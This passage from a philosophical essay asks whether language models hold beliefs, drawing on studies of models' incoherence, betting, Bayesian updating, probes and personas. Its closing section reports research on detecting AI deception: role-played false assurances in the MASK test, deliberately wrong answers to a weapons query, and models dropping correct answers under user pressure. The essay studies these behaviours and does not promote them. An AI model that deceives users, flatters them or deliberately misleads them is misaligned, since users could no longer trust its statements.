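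It is also unclear how much the models' beliefs changed. In the Moon conversation, GPT-4o called it "reasonable" to accept the user's claim but didn't directly say the claim was true. Someone can talk as if a man's tooth is gold, to avoid interrupting her friend's story, without believing that it is. We could test a model that has accepted Barcelona as Spain's capital by asking it, in the same conversation, to plan a visit to parliament. If it booked a hotel in Madrid, we would have little reason to say it had ever believed the capital was Barcelona.

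In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) told seven models that their answers were wrong and checked whether the models were more likely to abandon answers they had been less confident in. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Small, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that higher confidence always went with defending answers more often, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44.

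The researchers measured Llama's confidence in its answers to a set of factual questions in two ways. When they used the probability Llama gave to a one-letter answer saying that it had been right, it scored −0.89, meaning that it gave way more readily the more confident it was. When they used how often Llama repeated its answer over a hundred tries, it scored 0.64, meaning that it gave way less readily the more confident it was. We can't say whether Llama defended the answers it believed most strongly until we know which measure, if either, shows how strongly it believed them.

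A language model's answers in a guessing game may contradict each other without contradicting any belief the model holds. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) describes a version of twenty questions in which the model secretly picks an object and answers yes or no while the user tries to guess it. The model might say that the object is alive and later that it is made of steel. If it never wrote down its choice, even in private notes, each answer may have fit the conversation so far without all of them being about one particular object.

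### Stated probabilities and choices

Pal and colleagues also tested whether models change their minds correctly. They gave each model some of a patient's measurements, such as glucose level, and worked out how probable it considered diabetes. They then revealed the remaining measurements and did the same again. They also obtained the model's estimates of how likely those measurements were if the patient did or didn't have diabetes. Bayes' theorem says what the second probability should be:

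prob(ill given the new evidence) = prob(evidence if ill) × prob(ill) / [prob(evidence if ill) × prob(ill) + prob(evidence if well) × prob(well)].

Suppose a model first gives diabetes a probability of 0.2, and gives the new measurements a probability of 0.4 if the patient has diabetes and 0.1 if not. After seeing the measurements, it should give diabetes a probability of 0.08/(0.08 + 0.08), or 0.5. If it gives 0.8 instead, its answers are inconsistent. In the experiment, the average squared gap between the model's updated probability and the calculated one was 0.06 for Llama and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the others. A squared gap of 0.25 means that the probabilities differ by 50 percentage points. For every model except GPT-4o, the updated probability predicted the diagnosis less well than the initial one, although the model had more information by then.

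Here too, the researchers took the probability of a one-letter answer as the model's degree of belief. This is risky because someone who thinks diabetes is 60 per cent likely and has to answer "T" or "F" might choose "T" every time. Similarly, the model could give "T" a probability close to 1 without being nearly certain of diabetes. Pal and colleagues accept that some of the inconsistencies may come from poor ways of measuring confidence.

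That objection applies less to their betting experiment, in which they also asked models to state their probabilities in words. They took 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They gave the models the market's probability (45.4 per cent in this example) and asked them to bet. A model that thinks the event 70 per cent likely should bet on it at those odds. No model bet on the side its stated belief favoured more than 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models often bet on the other side in most cases. GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly on a coin toss, so they could do the arithmetic.

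The models may have switched sides because the betting prompt told them to form their own estimate first, and their fresh reasoning reached a different figure. The probability and the bet would then come from two different estimates, although each might fit the reasoning behind it. The influence of the market's probability explains the switch less well, because a model that moves from 70 per cent towards 45 per cent should bet less, not switch sides.

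A model's stated reasons may also fail to match its choices. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning. In one set of problems, a model chose between two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and then named the most important factor. They used 400 problems to estimate how much weight each model gave to each factor, then used the weights to predict its choices in 100 new problems.

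Across drugs and two other subjects, they predicted 80.4 per cent of choices correctly. But the model named the factor that contributed most to the predicted choice only 61 per cent of the time. Freedman and Toni call this *superficial belief*, because the models behave as if they have stable priorities but can only partly report them. People are often in the same position, like the woman who goes to law school to please her parents but thinks she just wants to be a lawyer.

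Some of the mismatches may arise because "most important" is ambiguous. Suppose a model gives efficacy a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1, and the drug it chooses is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety. Safety contributes 2 to the choice and efficacy 1.5. If the model names efficacy as most important, Freedman and Toni count this as a mismatch, even though the model generally gives efficacy more weight. The instruction was about that particular choice, so the model would still have misreported something, but less seriously than a reader might infer from the figure of 61 per cent.

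### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

A model's answers may all reflect the same belief even if they don't match exactly. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* by trying to predict some of a model's answers from others. They used 500 cases in each of three domains: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of Werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to forecast.

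For each case, they asked for sixteen outputs. One was a numerical probability, for example that the patient had kidney disease, and two were multiple-choice judgements of how likely this was. The other thirteen were decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. One decision came without special instructions, and the other twelve used four standards, each worded in three ways. For one standard, a model might have to act if the probability was at least one third, treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or decide on a bet that would win 2 points or lose 1. Someone who only wants the best expected result should act at the same probability under all three wordings.

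Smolin and Wilder supposed that each case had a single hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, which stood for the model's degree of belief. For each kind of decision, they fitted a curve of the form

logit(probability of "yes") = α + β × logit(*z*),

where logit(*x*) = ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). They required β to be positive, so that a stronger belief would always make "yes" more likely. The numbers α and β determine the *threshold*, the degree of belief at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no. They fitted the curves on about four fifths of the cases, using some of these to decide when to stop, and tested them on the rest. In the test, they estimated *z* from the three likelihood judgements and predicted all thirteen decisions, and then did the reverse.

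The nine models were GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, GLM-5, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and three sizes of Gemma 3. The method worked well for the most capable models. When one of these models gave different answers to two cases, the predictions ranked the cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They also explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. The method did much worse for weak models. For the best models, the predictions remained good in a domain that Smolin and Wilder hadn't used to fit the curves. A single stated probability also gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

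Now suppose a model says that an event is 60 per cent likely but refuses a bet that wins 2 points if it happens and loses 1 if it doesn't. The bet has an expected gain of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1, or 0.8, so the model should accept it if it wants points. It should accept whenever the probability is above one third. But suppose that its threshold for this kind of bet is really 0.7. With β set at 4, the curve gives these results:

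| Degree of belief | Expected gain from the bet | Probability that the model accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | under 1% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 15% |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 90% |
| 0.9 | 1.7 | over 99% |

The model turns down a good bet at 0.6, but it does so predictably, and its decisions still depend on the probability it assigns to the event. Smolin and Wilder found displaced thresholds like this mainly in the weaker models, which often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision worded differently. The strongest models stayed much closer to the thresholds in their instructions. A displaced threshold isn't always a mistake, since a cautious person might also refuse a bet at good odds.

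The same approach gives some evidence about whether a model is divided. If its reports and decisions drew on separate stores of information, like Ron's chess advice and his own moves, two hidden numbers should predict its answers better than one. Smolin and Wilder tried using two and found almost no improvement. They also used a test from *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026). If a model gives many patients the same probability of disease but screens only some of them, and those it screens turn out to be ill more often, its decisions must rely on information that its stated probability leaves out. Smolin and Wilder applied this test to their estimate of *z* instead of the stated probability, and found that capable models' decisions relied on very little information beyond that estimate.

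These results are limited in two ways. Ranking cases correctly is easier when some patients are obviously ill and others obviously well, so a model could score highly and still contradict itself about the doubtful ones. More importantly, each case concerns only one event. In a game with two werewolves, a model could answer consistently about each player and still assign the players probabilities of being a werewolf that add up to more than two.

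Differences between the studies may explain why Smolin and Wilder's results seem to conflict with those of Pal and colleagues, whose models often bet against their stated beliefs. The two studies had no models in common, and most of Pal's models were older or smaller than the best in Smolin and Wilder's later study. Pal and colleagues also asked about events in the distant future and showed the models a market price. They compared each bet with the bet that the stated probability would justify, whereas Smolin and Wilder tested whether the bet was predictable. A refusal to bet at 60 per cent could therefore be inconsistent by Pal's measure but still predictable by Smolin and Wilder's. Finding out whether newer models are more consistent would require giving them Pal's betting test.

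### How reasoning changes the answer

Many of these conflicts arise between separate runs of one model, and Smolin and Wilder found that a model can seem to believe different things in different runs. They took 30 cases from each domain and had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each write five different passages of reasoning about every case, without asking for a probability. They then continued from each passage five times, asking for a probability each time, which gave 750 answers for each model and domain.

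Answers that followed the same passage tended to be similar. On average, about half of the variation in answers within a case depended on which passage the model had written. In one run, for instance, the model might focus on a patient's age and answer about 30 per cent, while in another it might emphasize his normal blood pressure and answer about 10 per cent.

In a second experiment, they sampled twenty passages for each case and collected all sixteen outputs after each passage. Other answers that followed the same passage usually predicted a decision better than answers that followed a different one. Answers from a different passage still helped, so the runs also had much in common. If a model's stated probability in one run conflicts with its bet in another, the model may therefore have reached different conclusions in the two runs, rather than acting against its conclusion in either.

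### Must a next-word predictor be incoherent?

Goldstein argues that better training can't remove such conflicts, because they follow from the way language models work. Suppose that either Ana or Ben might win an election, but not both, and that a model is torn between three views of their chances:

| Probability of giving this view | Ana wins | Ben wins | One of them wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
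| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Suppose also that the model always gives its most probable answer. If we ask about Ana, it gives 30 per cent, because that answer has a probability of 0.4 and the others have 0.3 each. If we ask about Ben, it gives 40 per cent for the same reason. But if we ask how likely it is that one of them will win, two of the views give 30 per cent, so that answer has a probability of 0.6. The model therefore gives a lower probability to Ana or Ben winning than to Ben winning.

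We could make money from this. The model would pay $30 for a ticket worth $100 if Ana wins and $40 for a ticket worth $100 if Ben wins, and it would sell us a ticket worth $100 if either wins for $30. It would lose $40 whatever happens. A person torn between the same three views could avoid this by averaging them, giving Ana 21 per cent, Ben 25 per cent, and a win by either 46 per cent.

Goldstein constructs a similar case for choices, in which a model prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, and *c* to *a*, each with probability 0.6. Like the renter who can't settle on a house, the model might pay for one exchange after another and end up where it started. If its answers are drawn at random, it may even contradict itself when we repeat a single question.

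The argument relies on two assumptions. One is that the probabilities a model assigns to different answers fit together as if they came from a consistent set of views about the world. The other is that the model spreads its probability over more than one answer. Goldstein concedes that a model could in principle violate either assumption, but he thinks training discourages this. People answer the same question differently, so a model that predicts their writing accurately has to assign probability to several answers.

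But being unsure who will win an election is different from being unsure what to write next. A model could work out the averages in its reasoning and then give nearly all its probability to writing 21, 25 and 46 per cent. A model that predicts the next word can do this, just as it can be almost certain to write "4" after "2 + 2 =". Developers also train chatbots further to give answers that people prefer, and those answers need not be as varied as human writing. Goldstein mentions this further training but treats it as irrelevant. The chat models' nearly unanimous answers to Graham's questions suggest that models can settle on one answer, at least when it is fairly obvious.

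The argument therefore shows how a next-word predictor can become incoherent, but not that every one must. Even if every one did, this wouldn't show that models have no beliefs, since people fall short of ideal rationality too. Goldstein replies that human mistakes interrupt a general tendency to choose what seems best, whereas a language model follows its word probabilities, which explain its answers better than beliefs would. This is a serious objection to attributing beliefs to weak models. But Smolin and Wilder predicted most of what the best models did from one degree of belief per case, without looking at the models' word probabilities.

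Goldstein also allows that a model may be coherent within a single conversation. If it has already written that Ana's chance is 30 per cent and Ben's is 40, a capable model will almost certainly write 70 per cent for the two together, because its earlier answers are part of the text it is continuing. Similarly, David Lewis might not have made his second bet in Princeton if he had been reminded of his first. But a conversation can make a model consistent in the wrong way. In the conversations Sokol and colleagues describe, models that had agreed that friends must always trust each other could not consistently keep both that claim and their answer "Madrid", and they gave up the answer.

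## What to attribute to a model that contradicts itself

Suppose someone asks a language model whether it is legal to drive barefoot in the United States and gets the answer yes. Someone else asks the same question in a new conversation and gets the answer no. (It is legal in every state.) We could say that the model has no belief about this, that it has one belief and sometimes expresses it badly, that it has two beliefs in separate fragments, or that each conversation involves a different believer.

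Two answers can't tell us which verdict is right, but more questions might. Suppose we ask about barefoot driving 100 times in formal English and 100 times in slang. After each answer, in the same conversation, we ask the model to write a leaflet for tourists who are hiring a car. The verdicts lead us to expect different results, roughly like these invented ones:

| Verdict | "Legal" out of 100, formal English | "Legal" out of 100, slang | What the leaflet tells tourists |
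|---|---|---|---|
| No belief | Could be anything | Could be anything | Has no connection with the answer |
| One belief, sometimes badly expressed | 80 | 80 | Nearly always that it is legal |
| Two fragments | 95 | 10 | Usually that it is legal after formal English, and illegal after slang |
| A different believer in each conversation | 50 | 50 | The same as the answer in that conversation |

Real models needn't fit a single row. In Smolin and Wilder's results, for instance, a model's answers had much in common across runs but also depended partly on its reasoning in each run. This looks like a mixture of one belief and a different believer in each conversation.

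The leaflet is also weaker evidence than it seems. The model writes it by continuing a text that already contains its answer, so it may only be repeating that answer. We could check by changing "legal" to "illegal" in the transcript before we ask for the leaflet. If the model then wrote that tourists should keep their shoes on, it might only be following the transcript.

### Whether it believes anything

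Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns that words like "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see these systems as more human than they are. He argues that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because it only predicts what comes next in a text. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that the goal of a system's training doesn't determine how the system achieves it. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, yet people came to keep track of the truth, at least on some subjects. A model might likewise keep track of traffic law because this helps it predict what people write about driving.

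A language model may agree with contradictory claims in different conversations, but this is only weak evidence that it has no beliefs. Some of Sommer and Lombrozo's participants contradicted themselves about whales, and they surely had beliefs about whales. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) report in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that models' contradictions are sometimes cited by critics who call them "stochastic parrots", meaning that they only reproduce statistical patterns in text.

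One could also deny that the model's words mean anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's outputs have literal meanings only if the model has certain intentions, which it can't plausibly have. If they are right, the two answers about barefoot driving don't contradict each other. This is hard to accept, because two departure boards at a station contradict each other if they show different platforms for the same train, although neither board intends anything. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* also argues that a model's outputs can be true or false, and traces their meaning to the intentions behind its design. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats conversation with a chatbot as make-believe. On that view, the two answers might be like a novelist giving a character blue eyes in one chapter and brown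 in another.

Even if a model's outputs mean something, the model may not believe them, since a departure board displays meaningful text and believes nothing. A better reason to attribute beliefs to a model is that they explain what it does. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) sets out the interpretationist view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them and is rational. By this test, people have beliefs and apples don't. Lederman and Mahowald apply the test to cases in which a model invents a name for something new and uses it. They think attributing beliefs and intentions to the model explains this more easily than describing its workings in detail. A detailed physical explanation may also exist, but the same is true of people, and we still attribute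 beliefs to them.

Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that models pass. They think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, because a model whose behaviour changes greatly with small changes in wording doesn't seem to be pursuing any one goal. But they also describe coding agents, language models that can edit files and run programs. An agent breaks a large task into parts, writes some code, tests it, and changes its plan when a test fails. It is natural to explain this behaviour by what the agent believes about the code.

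This evidence is not decisive, because the user supplies the agent's goal and each session normally starts with no memory of earlier ones. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that models have robust internal representations of the world, but leave open whether they have beliefs. In our example, the question is whether "barefoot driving is legal" guides anything the model does besides its answer when asked about it.

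### Davidson on computers

Davidson's *Turing's Test* (1990) considers whether computers can think. The mathematician Alan Turing had proposed that a computer thinks if an interrogator can't distinguish its written answers from a person's. Davidson objected that such a conversation could show that the computer had mastered the grammar of a language, but not that it meant anything by its words. To find out what a speaker means by "shoe", an interpreter has to see what in their shared surroundings makes her use the word. Davidson also thought that a speaker must have a history of dealing with other people and with objects to mean anything. His complaint was that the test "does not allow enough of what is outside to be observed", not that it considered only outward behaviour.

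By this standard, our model's sensible talk about shoes and traffic law would not show that it had beliefs, even if it never contradicted itself. Inspecting the computer's program would not be enough by itself either. In *Representation and Interpretation*, published the same year, Davidson compared knowing a program to knowing the physiology of someone's nervous system, which is also not enough by itself for attributing beliefs. He allowed that a system can represent information without *having* it. A road atlas, for instance, represents Princeton as being in New Jersey but doesn't believe it.

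Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a reply to such objections, which is that a model is connected to cats, though indirectly. Cats caused people to write about them, and that text caused the model's internal states about cats. Davidson could answer that this is not a history of dealing with cats, since nobody has ever stood beside the model and corrected it for calling a fox a cat.

Davidson's objection has less force against systems that do more than converse. Many models now take in pictures as well as text, and in 2023 Google's PaLM-E combined a language model with a robot arm that could fetch a bag of potato chips on request. A coding agent and its user can both look at a file and a failed test, and each can correct the other about them. This gives an interpreter some of what Davidson found missing from Turing's test. His requirement applies to a speaker's language as a whole rather than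 to each belief separately, so it doesn't matter that nobody can point to the law on barefoot driving. People also learn about laws mostly from words.

Davidson's demand for a history is harder to meet. In 1987 he imagined that lightning struck a dead tree in a swamp and by chance turned it into an exact physical replica of him. The replica would greet his friends and go home to write philosophy, but Davidson argued that it would have no thoughts, because it had never learned any words. A new conversation with a model also begins without a past of its own. If the believer is the trained model, we can count its training as its history. If each conversation has its own believer, that believer looks more like the replica, unless it inherits the model's history. Davidson's argument therefore gives us some reason to treat the model, rather than something specific to each conversation, as the believer.

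Davidson also held that a thinker must have the idea of being mistaken. If we showed the model both its answers about barefoot driving, it might well agree that one must be wrong. But some models that Sokol and colleagues tested also abandoned correct answers under pressure, so admitting a mistake may be mere compliance.

### Looking inside the model

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, thinks we can find out what a system believes partly from its internal mechanisms. Davidson's interpreter, unlike Lewis's, has only behaviour to go on. For an artificial neural network, Chalmers proposes starting from the computational facts, including its structure, activity, inputs, outputs and history. He would like researchers to build a *thought log*, a program that records an AI system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, an entry might record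 that it wants to win and thinks it has an 80 per cent chance if it moves its queen to a certain square.

Our model's log would have to contain whole propositions. The ideas of driving and bare feet would presumably be active whether the model was about to say "legal" or "illegal", so finding them wouldn't show what it believed. Chalmers doesn't require the logged states to be beliefs in the full human sense. He says even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal, though it may not believe anything.

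Herrmann and Levinstein describe more exactly what researchers should look for. They want to find an internal mark that the model attaches to a sentence to classify it as true or false, perhaps with some degree of confidence, and then uses in deciding what to write. One way to look for it is with a *probe*, a separate program that tries to tell from the model's internal activity whether the sentence it is processing is true. Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for treating such a representation as a belief:

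1. *Accuracy*: it is mostly right on questions that we would expect the model to know about.
2. *Coherence*: it treats a sentence and its negation as opposites, gives the same verdict on sentences with the same meaning, and works for combinations of sentences.
3. *Uniformity*: it works in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
4. *Use*: the model relies on it to produce its output. Researchers can test this by altering the representation and seeing whether the model's answers get worse.

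A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy alone isn't enough, as Herrmann and Levinstein found when they tested probes that other researchers had trained to detect true sentences. The probes were right more than 80 per cent of the time on one set of common facts, but only 40 to 60 per cent of the time after Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes were evidently detecting something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but was not truth.

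Suppose we had a probe that met all four standards and used it in both conversations on the sentence "Driving barefoot is legal in every state". If it classified the sentence as true both times, we would have good evidence that the model had one belief and that one of its answers misreported it. If the probe's classification changed with the model's answer, the model would seem to believe different things in different conversations. Chalmers suggests treating unstable answers like what Schwitzgebel calls in-between belief. On this view, the model has no definite belief but perhaps has beliefs relative to a context. If the wording of the question reliably predicted the probe's result, we could say more specifically that the model had fragments.

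The probe might instead classify both the sentence and its negation as true in the same conversation. This would look like inconsistent belief, but by the coherence standard it also counts against the probe. Davidson's interpreter had the same problem with Carlos. A researcher who rejects every probe with inconsistent results can never use a probe to discover inconsistent beliefs. But Herrmann and Levinstein require only approximate coherence, so if the probe's results were coherent for thousands of other sentences, we could reasonably conclude that the model contradicted itself about barefoot driving.

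A model might also use one mechanism to state a fact and another to judge whether a statement is true. It could then say "legal" when someone asked about the law, and "false" when someone asked it to assess the sentence "It is legal". Two groups of researchers have studied these abilities separately:

- In 2022, Meng and colleagues studied how a model called GPT-J completes "The Eiffel Tower is in". They located activity that was important for producing "Paris" and altered the model so that it produced "Rome". As Chalmers reports, the altered model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it didn't name the Eiffel Tower when it had to complete "Rome has a tower called". Elga and Rayo's Jack had the same trouble with his neighbour's name and apartment number.
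- In 2023, Marks and Tegmark asked models to judge whether statements were true, and altered the activity that seemed to represent truth. They also found that models sometimes represent truth differently in positive and negative statements, even when both are about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this as weak evidence against uniformity.

Neither result shows whether stating and judging depend on the same mechanism. Researchers could find out by altering what a model states about the Eiffel Tower and checking whether its judgement of "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" changes too.

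In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that attempts to match a model's internal states to beliefs and desires are too fragile, and that interpretability should be based on behaviour. The findings about negation and the Eiffel Tower support their worry. But behaviour alone left four verdicts on the barefoot question. A probe could help us choose between them if it also predicted things like the leaflet. Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use requires roughly this.

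### Who has the belief

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each session with a model might produce a new agent. If someone asks for poetry one day and a game of chess the next, the agent playing chess wants to win but has no interest in poetry. On this view, the two answers about barefoot driving come from two believers who disagree, and neither is inconsistent.

These believers can't be the model, which is the same trained network in both conversations. They might be instances, each being one run of the model with a particular text. In the abstract of Lehigh University's *Selfridge Lecture*, Chalmers proposes that the thing we talk to is a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, rather than the abstract model or a piece of hardware. He credits it with "quasi-beliefs", a term that leaves open whether they are real beliefs. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares this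 entity to the shopping cart on a website. The cart may run on different computers around the world at different times, but the customer still has one cart with the same items.

Chalmers also draws a parallel with the television series *Severance*, in which office workers have an operation that separates their memories of work and home. At work they speak the same language and know the same general facts, but can't remember what they did at home. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics of these conversations and leaves out phenomenology, the study of what experience is like. For our question, memory seems to matter more than experience, since a believer can compare two thoughts only if both are available to it.

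But if every conversation has a new believer, a model could never contradict itself between conversations, no matter how erratic its answers were. Vogel made a similar complaint about Davidson's division of Carlos, which seemed to replace one irrational man with two sensible ones. The *model's* reliability about traffic law also matters to users, because their next question will go to a new instance.

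Goldstein and Levinstein mention a useful distinction between a model's lasting dispositions and its passing thoughts, if it has any. The dispositions depend on the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards, while the thoughts would be patterns of activity in one run. We can therefore attribute standing beliefs to the model and occurrent beliefs to its instances. In our example, one instance thinks barefoot driving is legal, another thinks it is illegal, and no instance thinks both.

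Whether the model has two contradictory standing beliefs depends on the pattern of its answers. If it answers "legal" half the time however the question is worded, it seems to have no settled belief. If it reliably answers "legal" to formal questions and "illegal" to questions in slang, and acts accordingly each time, there is much better reason to attribute two beliefs to it.

Personas matter less in this example. If a user asks the model to play a stern police officer who thinks barefoot driving is a crime, the belief belongs to the character, as it would if an actor played the part. But nobody asked for a character in either conversation, and the same helpful assistant seems to have answered both times. A persona could explain the difference only if something such as the slang had led the model to play someone else.

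### How far the model resembles a divided mind

Instances of one model resemble the parts of Carlos's mind in some ways. They agree about nearly everything because they share weights, and each is usually more consistent than the group. Their contradictions persist because nothing brings the conflicting answers together.

In Davidson's account, the parts of a divided mind affect one another, as when D's belief that he is bald leads him to believe that he isn't. Two instances of a model share no running state, so what happens in one conversation doesn't affect the other. One instance also can't hide anything from another. Unlike Carlos or Freud's patients, the model has no evident motive for keeping its answers apart.

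Lewis's mistake about Princeton is a closer comparison, because he had no motive either. But Lewis had the same memories whether he was thinking about the street or the railway, and he eventually noticed that his beliefs conflicted. An instance can't notice that it contradicts what was said in another conversation unless someone tells it. The two instances are more like people who studied the same textbooks and remember one page differently.

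Developers can make the resemblance closer by letting a model keep notes from earlier conversations. Suppose our model reads in its notes that barefoot driving is legal, and that it checked the law in every state. The current user has bet a friend that it is illegal and badly wants the model to agree. If a desire to please him led the model to disregard the note and believe him, that desire would have caused a belief without being evidence for it, much as in Carlos's case. But the model might instead still believe the note and simply tell the user what he wanted to hear.

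### Whether it lied

Goldstein and Levinstein offer another possible explanation of unstable answers. A model might have stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people. Its contradictions would then be evidence of lying, not of a lack of beliefs.

Suppose we ask our model in a neutral conversation whether barefoot driving is legal, and it says yes. In a second conversation, we tell it that it works for a company that sells driving shoes, and it tells a customer that barefoot driving is illegal. Many tests would count the second answer as a lie. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that such tests assume the model still believes what it believed in the first conversation. The tests need this assumption because a model states a known falsehood only if it believes the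 opposite of what it says.

So we can't count lies without deciding what the model believes. If it believes nothing about barefoot driving, it can't lie about it. If it has one belief that it often misstates, the answer to the customer may be an accident, and we would have to check whether this happens more often when it is selling shoes. If its beliefs are fragmented, or if each conversation has a separate believer, both answers may have been sincere.

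Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that instructions sometimes seem to change a model's beliefs. They told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini kept saying it was Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise, though strong contrary evidence could change its answer. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. The researchers think that simply telling Gemini it was Qwen probably changed what it believed about itself, in which case its false answers were honest.

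A different result came from MASK, a test of whether a model says false things when told to play various roles. In one scenario, Gemini 2.5 Pro was a secret agent whose facility had suffered a security breach. It assured the President that everything was secure, but also described its own posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a novel. When Gemini was told, after MASK's instructions, that it could stop role-playing, it almost always identified itself correctly. Here it seems to have known that what it said was false, but may not have been trying to make anyone believe it.

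In another test, a user says that the right answer to a multiple-choice question about viruses will help him make a biological weapon, and asks for only a letter in reply. Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, followed by a statement that it was deliberately disrupting his plan. Someone who wanted to deceive him would be very unlikely to tell him this.

Smith and colleagues explain why these cases are hard to settle. If we know what someone wants and what she does, we can often work out what she believes. We can do this with animals because we know roughly what they want, such as food and safety. With a model, we are unsure of both its beliefs and its goals, and in an ordinary conversation all it does is produce more text. When its statements conflict, we may have no other evidence, such as Ben's drive to the bridge, of which one expresses its belief.

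They consider three ways to solve this problem. A model may write in its reasoning that it intends to mislead the customer, which would settle the matter, but models don't always write down the reasoning that produces their answers. Researchers can train a model to believe something false, but they still have to check whether it really believes it, which is the original problem. A probe might detect lies directly, but we could trust it only after testing it on clear examples of lying.

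Smith and colleagues think it may help to study models that act as well as talk. The shoe company could also have the model fill in a form for the company's lawyers in the same conversation. If the model regularly told the lawyers that barefoot driving was legal and the customers that it wasn't, neither chance nor separate conversations could explain the difference. The model would also have an obvious motive, since the false answer sells shoes. Even then, the model might think the company and its customers were imaginary.
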